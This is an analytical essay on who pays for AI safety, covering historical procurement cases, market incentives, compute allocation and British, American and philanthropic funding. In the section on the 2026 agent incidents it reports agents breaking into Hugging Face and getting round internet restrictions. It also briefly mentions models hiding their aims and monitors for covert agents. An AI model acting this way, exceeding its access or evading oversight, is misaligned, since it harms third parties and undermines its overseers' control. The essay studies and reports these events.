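| Planted flaws (70 in total) | 54 | 43 |
| Real flaws in Java software | 12 | 11 |
| Real flaws in C software | 6 | 0 |

The organisers had not planted the 18 real flaws, and nobody knows how many others the teams missed. CyberScoop reported that the systems fixed none of the six real flaws in C, a language used in much of the software that runs computers and networks. Six cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that results on planted flaws may overstate how well the systems fix real ones.

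The average fix took 45 minutes. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* put the cost at about $152 per successful task, such as proving or fixing a flaw. Computing and AI models for the final cost $359,000 in total, excluding the teams' two years of work. DARPA had allocated $29.5 million for prizes across the competition, including $4 million for the winner, Team Atlanta. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the teams more than $1 million in credits for their models, according to Axios.

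Teams had to agree to release their systems publicly to compete in the final and accept prizes. That made the tools free to any software maintainer, but somebody still had to install them, pay for computing and check the proposed fixes. The organisers evidently did not expect release alone to be enough, because they set aside another $1.4 million for finalists that could show they had deployed their systems in critical infrastructure (The Record, *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*, 2025). This money rewards adoption but doesn't provide a continuing customer. The competition showed that the tools could find and fix flaws cheaply, but not how many maintainers would use them.

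### Sulphur scrubbers and a market created by law

Scrubbers remove sulphur dioxide from a power station's exhaust gas, usually by bringing the gas into contact with wet limestone. Sulphur dioxide irritates the lungs and causes acid rain, but most of the harm falls on people other than the power company. Three London power stations removed it from their exhaust gas as early as 1926, but scrubbers still had no market forty years later. Through the 1960s, American power companies relied mostly on cheaper measures, such as burning fuel with less sulphur or building tall chimneys that spread the pollution further away.

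Federal regulation created a market for scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from power station exhaust, though the government bought very little itself. Standards issued in 1971 and 1979 required new coal-fired power stations to remove up to 90 per cent of their sulphur dioxide. The number of American companies selling scrubbers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s, according to *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005).

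The government also funded research on scrubbers. Taylor and colleagues compared the effects of research money and regulation using patents, laboratory budgets, conference papers and interviews with experts. They found regulation, and even the expectation of it, led to more invention than public research spending did. The two policies overlapped and the study covers only one technology, so it can't separate their effects cleanly. But the industry's late arrival also suggests that demand was the main thing missing.

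Costs then fell with experience, much as they had for chips. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2004) found that wider use of scrubbers predictably lowered operating costs at existing plants and made new equipment cheaper and more efficient. The leading type of scrubber can now reliably remove more than 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide.

The form of the regulation affected what companies improved. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) found that inventions made under the older rules lowered operating costs but did little to make scrubbers remove more pollution. A plant that already met the standard gained nothing by exceeding it. A 1990 law introduced tradable pollution permits, which let companies sell the permits they no longer needed. Inventions from the 1990s did help scrubbers remove more pollution.

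Even a legal requirement did not guarantee steady sales. Demand for scrubbers grew more slowly in the 1980s than expected when the government was preparing the 1979 standards, and it fell short of expectations again after the 1990 law. Many suppliers merged or left the business. A legislature can also require more than engineers can deliver. In 1990, California required carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, but it had to scale back the rule because carmakers could not make them at a reasonable cost, according to ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018).

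### Comparing the cases

| | Did the buyer need it? | Could anyone measure it? | Was the demand kept up? | Did other customers follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, B2 to A1 | Yes, at some agencies | Partly, through proofs and design reviews | No, agencies accepted less | Hardly any outside defence |
| Orange Book, C2 | Less clearly | Features yes, resistance to attack no | Yes, after 1987 | Yes, but perhaps they would have anyway |
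| HACMS | Yes | Largely, by proof and attack tests | No promise to buy | Some companies use similar methods |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Partly, as one user of open-source software among many | Yes for planted flaws | Prizes only | Not established |
| Scrubbers | No, the law required it | Yes | Yes, but below forecasts | Power companies were the main customers from the start |

A buyer's own need was neither necessary nor sufficient to create a market. Power companies did not need cleaner smoke, but the law required controls on all their new coal-fired plants, so a company could not save money by leaving them out. Military agencies needed secure computers, but each could waive the requirement and get a cheaper, newer machine. The benefit was immediate, while a leak was only a possibility and might have harmed another part of the government.

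Stricter government buying would probably have produced only a small, specialised market, because by the 1980s the government was a small part of the computer market. This also limited the Defense Department's attempt to spread the Ada programming language. A few agencies could sustain a product built for their needs, as they did with the Standard Mail Guard, and a descendant of SCOMP was still on sale in 2014. Steadier orders might have kept more such products on the market, but they would not have made ordinary businesses want military classification labels.

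Keeping a promise to buy isn't enough either. Under the C2 rule, agencies bought the rated systems, but the rating measured features and paperwork and did not predict how well a system would survive an attack. HACMS and the AI Cyber Challenge tested security more directly, using hired attackers and planted flaws. But security tests go out of date, because attackers change their methods when defences improve. Regulators of power stations had an easier task, because an instrument in the chimney measures the sulphur itself and its readings remain a valid measure of pollution.

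## Which AI safety techniques does the market already pay for, and which does it leave out?

AI developers pay for safety work that helps them sell a model or avoid trouble. They have much less reason to pay for work that benefits strangers, as a factory's smoke filter does, or whose benefits arrive many years later.

Training on human feedback is the clearest commercial success among AI safety techniques. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Without such training, a language model mostly continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, Rosenblatt (2025) argues that the leading developers use this training because competition requires it, whatever they think about safety.

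Developers also pay to reduce ordinary errors, such as invented facts, because customers notice them and can switch to a rival. Misuse filters check requests and answers and block those that would help with a cyberattack, for example. The victim of an attack is usually not the developer's customer, but a scandal or a new law could still reduce the developer's sales. Agents are AI systems that take actions such as running programs. Containment limits what they can access and monitors what they do.

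Demand is weaker for four other techniques. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. Scalable oversight lets people check a system more capable than they are, for instance by having a second AI look for the system's mistakes. A formal guarantee would give an AI model the kind of proof that protected DARPA's helicopter. In an independent audit, outsiders test a model and the developer's claims about it.

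| Technique | What the developer gains | Who else gains | Does the market pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | A product people want | Users | Yes |
| Reliability work | Customers who stay | People affected by customers' mistakes | Yes |
| Misuse filters | Less risk of scandal and lawsuits | Victims of attacks and crime | Partly |
| Containment of agents | Fewer incidents that stop its work | Owners of other computer systems | Partly |
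| Interpretability | Some help in finding faults | Everyone, if it exposes dangerous aims in later models | A little |
| Scalable oversight | Better training on hard tasks | Everyone, mostly later | A little |
| Formal guarantees | Little so far | Everyone, if they become practical for AI models | Hardly |
| Independent audit | A credential for cautious buyers | Regulators and the public | Where buyers ask for it |

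The answers also depend on who is buying. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the American think tank CNAS, distinguishes four markets: businesses, governments, consumers, and developers' own use of their models. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be the more cautious customers. Consumers often know less than the seller about a product's safety, and some of the harm from their use falls on others. When developers use their own models, no outside customer can ask for anything and the public sees little. CNAS based this on interviews and existing research and did not measure what any of these buyers would pay.

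### An accident larger than the firm

Suppose a technique costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. The developer's owners can lose at most the $2 billion their company is worth.

yearly benefit to society = 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

yearly benefit to the firm = 0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million

The firm would be $8 million a year worse off if it bought the technique, so it declines, and society misses out on a net gain of $90 million. A lower discount rate would not change the decision, because the cost and the benefit fall in the same year. A funder who covered the $8 million would have to pay it every year.

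A firm with $10 billion to lose would break even. The largest AI developers are worth more than that, but their decision depends on the loss they expect, which could be much smaller than their value if nobody can trace the accident to their model.

The answer can change if the $10 million is a single payment. At the 15 per cent discount rate used earlier for a private investor, $2 million a year takes about ten years to repay it. Developers replace their models much sooner than that, and a technique that works on one model may fail on the next.

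The example also assumes that everybody knows how much the technique helps. A fall in the yearly chance of an accident from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent would be hard to detect in accident records, so a developer could doubt the benefit in good faith. Buyers of secure computers also had trouble judging how secure a machine was, but they could hire someone to test it by attacking it.

### When competing clients rent the same model

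Smaller accidents give the market more to work with. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one provider that rents a language model to several competing companies. They might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency suffers the damage to its reputation, and both sides can reduce the number of such accidents by giving the model more safety training. They move in this order:

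1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The clients compete for customers.

A client's costs, including the cost of accidents, follow this formula:

cost per unit of output = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the provider's safety training and *k* is the client's own. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's training suits each client's business less well than the client's own. *a* is the cost that would remain even after perfect training, *b* measures how much accidents cost the user of a poorly trained model, and β measures how quickly training reduces them.

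A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. These sales add to the client's profit but only move between companies within the industry, so clients invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five clients, β equal to 1 and products that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas give 53 per cent more safety training than the level that maximises that profit. This is still about 3 per cent less than the best level for companies and consumers together, because consumers gain when lower costs reduce prices.

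The provider, by contrast, pays none of the cost of accidents in the main version of the model, so it profits from safety only through higher fees. If it charges a flat fee and has the same bargaining power as its clients, it gets half of what they gain. If ρ is also 0.5, it supplies a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's profit, provided that the clients still add some of their own. The clients would be better off if they jointly paid for more, but each bargains alone, after the provider has invested.

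In this case, the shortfall wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe. Each client adds training until it reaches the level of safety it wants, so five companies repeat work that the provider could have done once. Subsidizing the provider would save the clients some of this work but leave the final level of safety unchanged, because they would do less as the provider did more. Subsidizing the clients would raise the level of safety, as would subsidizing the provider once the clients were adding no training of their own.

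Moving part of the clients' existing liability to the provider would also leave safety unchanged, since the provider would recover the cost through its fees. New fines for accidents usually increase investment in the model, though they reduce everyone's profits and could slow the adoption of AI.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer with more training. The model also assumes perfect enforcement of safety rules and has not been fitted to data from real companies. It explains why a travel agency might pay for a better-behaved chatbot. But a travel agency could not lose anything close to $100 billion, so the argument does not carry over to the larger accident.

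### When safety costs performance, and when it adds to it

A developer may also refuse a technique because it makes the product worse. The *alignment tax* is the extra cost or lost performance that comes with making an AI system safer. For example, when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it warned customers that its safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse and slow, pause or stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI's rival Anthropic was meanwhile advertising 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60 per cent fewer per session on cybersecurity for some users.

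Anthropic evidently expected customers to value fewer interruptions. A filter that more accurately distinguishes a doctor from a poisoner would interrupt less and protect just as well, so it would be worth paying for. But a filter that lets more through would also interrupt less, and the figures Axios reported do not show how much of the improvement came from accuracy.

Rosenblatt argues that the tax is often negative, meaning safer models also perform better. He quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic reported that "our alignment interventions actually enhance the capabilities of large models". (Alignment means making a system do what its developers and users intend.) He also cites ten recent research results. In one, a model trained to criticise wrong solutions became better at mathematics with only about 50,000 examples and an hour of training. In another, researchers averaged a model's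 internal settings from before and after feedback training, which preserved more of its original abilities. This second result implies that feedback training weakens some abilities, but that engineers can reduce the loss.

His company, AE Studio, works on alignment and wants government support for it, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Most of the ten results concern factual accuracy, mathematics or planning, where a user can see whether the answer has improved. They are good evidence that developers will pay for reliability. One of the ten uses interpretability to steer a model's answers more precisely, which suggests that interpretability research has some commercial value. None tests whether people can detect a capable model that is hiding its aims.

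### What the agent incidents of 2026 cost developers

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

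In September another agent got round a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

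During pauses like these, a company cannot sell its product or fully use its expensive computers. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes misbehaving AI agents as an operational risk that grows as they gain access to real systems. He expects failures to hurt developers through lawsuits, tighter regulation, security spending, slower releases and lost trust among business customers.

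This changes private incentives, and can lead firms to pay for some protection of strangers too. Suppose the $10 million technique from the earlier example also cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million interruption to the developer's business by 2 percentage points. That is worth another $10 million a year to the firm, bringing its total benefit to $12 million. The firm therefore buys the technique without a subsidy, and society also gets the protection against the $100 billion accident.

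But this works only for techniques that reduce both risks. The incidents give developers a reason to build stronger barriers around their agents, watch them more closely and test them longer before release. They give much less reason to prepare for a future model that behaves well in every test and pursues a different aim later, because such a model would cause no incident until it was too late. Interpretability might expose such a model, and developers have some use for it now because it could also help investigators understand why today's agents broke the rules. Oversight of systems more capable than any now in use is less useful to developers in the short term.

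OpenAI's decisions are also ambiguous evidence about the market. The company may have stopped because it expected another incident to cost more than the delay, or because its managers worried about harm to others. In the second case, a competitor with different managers might have carried on.

### Whose computing power should safety research take?

Safety research needs computing power that a developer could use to serve customers or train stronger models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks which of these uses should be reduced if a regulator wants more safety research. In the starting case, a developer puts 50 per cent of its computing power into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. Over 18 months, capability advances from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top experts.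 The regulator wants to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, while limiting how much service customers lose.

Taking computing power from capability research delays each dangerous level of capability, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare. Taking it from customers instead does not delay stronger models. But slowing capability research also keeps risky models at each level in use for longer, and customers wait longer both for better models and for the computing power that finishing the research would free up.

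At the allocation Gan uses for the comparison, taking computing power from research reduces the danger by 25 per cent more than taking the same amount from customers. It can also cost customers more service in the long run. The cheaper source depends on how much of the computing power released at the end could serve customers:

| Source of extra safety computing | Reduction in danger per unit of lost customer service |
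|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Research, if customers can use all the released power at once | 0.062 |
| Research, if customers can use none of it | 0.111 |

Customers alone should give up computing power if they can use more than 63.5 per cent of the total after the 18 months, which is the break-even point. Below that, capability research should give up some too. If the regulator is willing to sacrifice much more customer service, research should contribute even above the break-even point, because each further cut harms customers more than the last.

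The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 42.9 per cent if extra service loses value more slowly than Gan assumes, and rises above 100 per cent, meaning research should always contribute, if it loses value much faster. By Gan's calculation, research should also be cut if it starts with more than 64 per cent of computing power. According to Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale, at most 27 per cent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went towards paying customers. Gan concludes that capability research should give way at Anthropic, but notes that the other 73 per cent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 per cent.

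The risk figures are assumptions. The starting 75 per cent chance of catastrophe comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan also tries 25 per cent. With more safety research, paid for by customers and concentrated early in the period, the chance falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent. These reductions can't be used as evidence that safety research works, because they follow largely from another assumption, that a year's pause at the start would cut the chance from 75 to 40 per cent.

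The developer in this model also has no interests of its own and carries out the regulator's plan. A real developer would lose revenue by taking computing power from customers and might lose its lead by taking it from research. Both losses are forms of alignment tax, and the developer would prefer that its competitors bear them.

### Safety research that makes models stronger

A *capability spillover* is a gain in an AI system's power that comes from safety research. Critics of subsidies can point to training on human feedback, which began partly as a safety method and helped make language models a mass-market product. Public money for similar work might lead to dangerous systems sooner. Spillovers usually strengthen the case for funding research, as they did for early computers, but here they could undo the intended safety benefit.

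One reply is that developers already have a commercial reason to pay for the techniques with the largest spillovers, so a funder can leave those to them and spend its money on work that does little for performance. This conflicts with one of Rosenblatt's proposals, that computing centres on federal land should reserve a share of their capacity for "capability-friendly" alignment research. That is the research developers are most likely to fund anyway, so the requirement would probably add the least safety work and the most capability.

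The spillover is hard to predict. Someone who learns how a model represents a mistake may also learn how to build a better model. Gan notes that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research than from customer service. Gan also notes that Anthropic based its estimate that safety takes up about 6 per cent of its research computing on best-effort labels for a single week.

Another reply is that a modest spillover may do little harm. Gan tested a case in which computing power used for safety research advanced capability a fifth as much as the same amount used for capability research. With safety research at 14.5 per cent of computing power, the chance of catastrophe was 58.7 per cent, compared with 58.1 per cent without the spillover. Stronger AI systems arrived a little sooner, but most of the gain in safety remained. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and Gan's model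 has only one developer, so it leaves out rivals who might copy the improvement and speed up too.

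## What AI safety research have governments and foundations paid for?

Governments and foundations fund several AI safety techniques that developers have little commercial reason to pay for, including scalable oversight and formal guarantees. The best-documented public programmes are British. Coefficient Giving, an American foundation, has committed more money than all of these programmes combined. Some AI developers have also contributed to the British government's research fund.

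### Sixty projects in eight countries

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models. In July 2025 the institute started a research fund with over £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

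The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose the 60 from more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average was about £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects.

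Some partners paid for projects through their own programmes. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research used its research programme to fund two projects at Amii, a Canadian AI institute (Amii, 2026). The fund also offers computing power, advice from the institute's researchers and venture capital from private investors. The venture capital is for techniques that could become products, and it is the only support meant to help bring them to paying customers.

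LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little will of its own as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims. Scientist AI is a form of scalable oversight because an AI does part of the checking.

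The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. They and their colleagues model how an AI system's behaviour changes as it adapts to its user, and what happens if developers build the system to forget. Developers can control a system by making it forget a conversation, which economists have had little reason to study because employers can't do this with employees.

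At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal settings during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions. The project will also test whether a related technical change speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, developers will have a commercial reason to adopt the work, but an alignment fund will also have paid for research that makes AI more capable.

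DSIT had said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, applications were closed. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

### The institute's own budget

Mint's opinion article *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The announcement doesn't specify what period the money covers or how much will go to outside researchers.

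The AI Security Institute runs a smaller grant scheme, the Challenge Fund, which is worth £5 million according to Turner's *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security*. It offers between £50,000 and £200,000 per project. In *AISI Challenge Fund*, the institute asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition is meant to prevent crowding out, but officials have little besides the applicant's word to check it against.

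The government has also planned to buy research. In January 2025, DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) proposed an agreement with several suppliers, worth an estimated £19.5 million over three years. The suppliers would test models for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, try to break their safeguards, and recruit volunteers for studies. The institute would be well placed to judge the quality of this work because it needs it for its own tests. However, the notice only invited suppliers to a meeting and did not commit DSIT to anything.

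The Treasury's October package included £60 million for a scheme that pays companies to solve problems for the government. The scheme covers health and care as well as AI security and assurance, and the HM Treasury announcement doesn't give separate amounts for each. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, lists £80 million for research procurement, so the two figures may cover different things.

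### ARIA cancels its largest grant

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme set out to give AI systems the kind of guarantee that engineers can already give for some ordinary software:

1. People, later helped by AI, write a *world model*, a mathematical description of the setting in which the system will act.
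2. They write a specification of what counts as safe there, including how likely a failure may be.
3. An AI system produces a controller, along with a proof that the controller meets the specification in that world model.
4. A separate program checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it.

For an electricity grid, the world model might describe how supply and demand vary, and the specification might limit the chance of a blackout. The controller would decide which power stations to run. If the world model leaves out a kind of storm, the proof doesn't cover it.

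ARIA paid mathematicians and computer scientists to develop the languages for writing such models. It told prospective applicants that it also planned to award a single £18 million grant for machine-learning research. The winner would have needed strong governance to keep its decisions in line with the programme's aim of benefiting humanity.

ARIA cancelled the competition in late 2025, shortly before applications were due to close. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained why in an interview published by ARIA (2025). He had thought he would more likely than not choose nobody, because he expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the capabilities soon. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

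Dalrymple's reasoning is a good example of a funder withdrawing because it expects the market to pay. ARIA probably avoided spending £18 million on something developers were about to build anyway. But developers may build it without the governance that ARIA had demanded from the winner.

ARIA now concentrates on mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. To support the new plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program without help, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The thesis also describes uses in electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials, with benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. If companies in those industries receive much of that benefit, they will have reason to buy the tools themselves, so a market for this part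 of the programme would develop, though late.

A second ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate, negotiate and verify things with one another securely. ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs* state that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage. Teams can get £100,000 to £3 million for 3 to 18 months, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA also offered a contract of up to £10 million to build an arena for open competitions that test AI systems. It had planned to launch the arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*.

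### American agencies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the British institute's American counterpart, gets just $10 million a year, according to Mint. DARPA has funded related research for longer. Its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, looked for ways to make machine-learning systems explain their outputs in terms users could follow. A later programme tried to protect such systems from inputs designed to cause errors. As with its secure helicopter software, DARPA was paying for qualities the armed forces would need in their own equipment.

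The National Science Foundation funds academic research but does not use the results itself. In 2023 it announced a $20 million programme with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) on the safety of machine-learning systems.

### A foundation that decides in weeks

Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety and security, including efforts to bring more people into the field, rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and committed $352 million in August alone.

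Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution plans to use AI for part of the reasoning in alignment theory and to test ideas in small and medium-sized experiments. It aims either to increase confidence that alignment works or to find out why it is hard. It has ruled out large training runs, which should limit how much its work also advances AI capabilities.

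Of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, $108 million is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. These conditions protect the foundation from paying for staff and computers that Resolution can't use. But they are not demand pull, because the money doesn't depend on Resolution producing a technique that works.

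Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant. It took only 12 days to approve $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, much as at ARPA's computing office in the 1960s. This process is fast enough to suit researchers who think very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, but it also lets a few people decide much of what the field works on.

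The foundation describes staff time as the main limit on its work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that when the foundation hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. The post is partly an appeal for applicants, but if it is right, more money alone would achieve little, and a government could help more by hiring people who can judge proposals.

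Other grants come from groups of funders or from developers. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the non-profit FAR.AI announced more than $30 million from several funders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, gave over $5 million to 11 grantees through its AI Safety Fund. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The developer Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

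### How large is the public share?

| Programme | Sum | Period | Instrument | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27m | First round | Grants | Awarded |
| AI Security Institute | About £66m | Each year | Agency budget | Reported |
| Increase for the institute | £120m | Not stated | Agency budget | Announced October 2026 |
| Challenge Fund | £5m | Not stated | Grants | Announced |
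| Institute's research framework | £19.5m | Three years | Purchases | Proposed January 2025 |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Not stated | Mainly grants | Budget; £18m grant cancelled |
| Scaling Trust | Nearly £50m | Not stated | Grants and a contract | Budget |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10m | Each year | Agency budget | Reported |
| National Science Foundation programme | $20m | From 2023 | Grants | Announced, partly philanthropic |
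| AI Safety Fund | Over $5m | One group of grantees | Grants | Paid |
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | 2025 | Grants | Committed |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1bn | 2026 | Grants | Expected |
| Resolution (part of the row above) | $160m | Not stated | Grant | $108m firm, $52m conditional |

Most of these sums are budgets or promises, and the recipients will have spent less so far.

One year's budget for the British and American institutes, plus the full Alignment Project and both ARIA programmes, comes to about $280 million, using the rate of about $1.34 to the pound implied by OpenAI's £5.6 million ($7.5 million) contribution. That is about 22 per cent of the combined total when added to the $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. Including the British institute's whole £120 million increase would raise the public share to 31 per cent. Before 1960, by contrast, the American government provided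 about three-quarters of the money for computing.

This comparison is very rough. It makes the public share look larger by counting several years of ARIA's budget as one year's, including a programme that ARIA doesn't consider safety research, and treating the Alignment Project as entirely public. It also leaves out DARPA, the National Science Foundation and other governments, which makes the public share look smaller. The figure for early computing also covers the whole technology, while this one covers only safety.

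The largest omission is what developers spend on their own safety research. Including it would reduce the public share, possibly by a lot. Anthropic estimates that safety takes up about 6 per cent of its research computing, but a share of computing can't be added to a sum of money. One indication of developers' resources is that OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new British biosecurity laboratory, more than seven times the Alignment Project's total. The credits may cost the companies much less than their stated value.

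Public funders provide too small a share of the money for AI safety research to have the influence that the armed forces had over early chips. Public money matters most where foundations and developers are unlikely to spend.

### From a grant to a developer's practice

In their announcements, none of these funders names a grant-funded technique that a frontier developer has adopted as regular practice. This is only weak evidence that the grants have failed, because the Alignment Project announced its first awards in February 2026, and even magnetic-core memory took years to replace competing technologies. A developer can also use a published idea without recording who paid for it.

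Some funders and grantees do report progress towards getting their work used. ARIA describes work with industrial partners that could help deliver more medicines on time, but these partners use AI rather than develop frontier models. FAR.AI hopes to influence the safety standards that leading developers adopt by 2028.

Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, comes closest to a documented practical result. It studies how to keep a model from causing harm even if it has bad aims, and how a model might pretend to share its trainers' aims. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In this case the funding supported useful expertise, as SAGE's did, but did not produce a technique that a developer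 adopted.

Funders could make adoption easier to trace by asking developers which published methods they use and whether they would have developed them anyway. Developers might refuse for commercial reasons, but a fund with developers among its donors is well placed to ask.

### Does developers' money compromise a public fund?

OpenAI told the press that its funding does not "influence the existing process" by which the Alignment Project chooses projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, administers the grant, and the AI Security Institute runs the selection. At the average grant size, OpenAI's money would pay for about 12 projects. If the company has no say in which ones, its contribution is a clear gain for outside research.

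A donor can still influence a fund without choosing projects. The institute tests the most advanced AI models, including those made by OpenAI and Anthropic, which both contribute to the fund. If the institute hopes for more money, it has a reason to avoid offending either company. There is no sign that this has affected its work. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the total and almost half of the £12 million added in February. The announcements don't include the amounts given by the government, Anthropic, Microsoft or the foundations, so outsiders can't work out how much the fund depends on companies. Publishing the size of each contribution would fix this at almost no cost.

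Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and LawZero, which he founded, received one of the project's grants. This is a possible conflict of interest, though it doesn't involve a company. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and an advisory board may have no part in choosing projects. The institute mentioned reviewers and a moderation board in its announcement but didn't explain how they handled such cases.

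Developers may also prefer to fund research that doesn't threaten their current business. OpenAI says it wants to support work that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". That is a good reason to fund unusual, long-term research that markets neglect, but such research is also unlikely to delay OpenAI's next product. A developer would be much less likely to welcome a study showing that a model already on sale can't be controlled, so a public fund should keep enough money of its own to pay for such studies.

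## Can government purchasing rules make AI developers supply more safety?

Developers can ignore a safety technique that came out of a research grant, but they have more reason to use it if the government won't buy an AI system without it. The think tank CNAS recommends that governments use their purchases to create demand for safe and secure AI. A government could require a test, an outside audit or a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use.

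### How a safety case would work in a purchase

Nicolai, in a student project for an AI governance course in 2024, proposed that public buyers ask for safety cases within their existing procedures. The developer would have to answer the question "How do you know that your system is safe enough?" An agency that wants an AI system to help assess unemployment claims might proceed as follows:

1. The agency names the failure it most wants to avoid, such as refusing someone who is entitled to benefits, and sets a limit of one wrongful refusal in 1,000 claims.
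2. Each bidder submits test results and an argument that its system will stay below the limit.
3. Independent assessors run their own tests on claims the bidder has not seen, and look for gaps in the argument.
4. The agency chooses among the bidders that pass. The contract requires a new assessment whenever the developer replaces the model.

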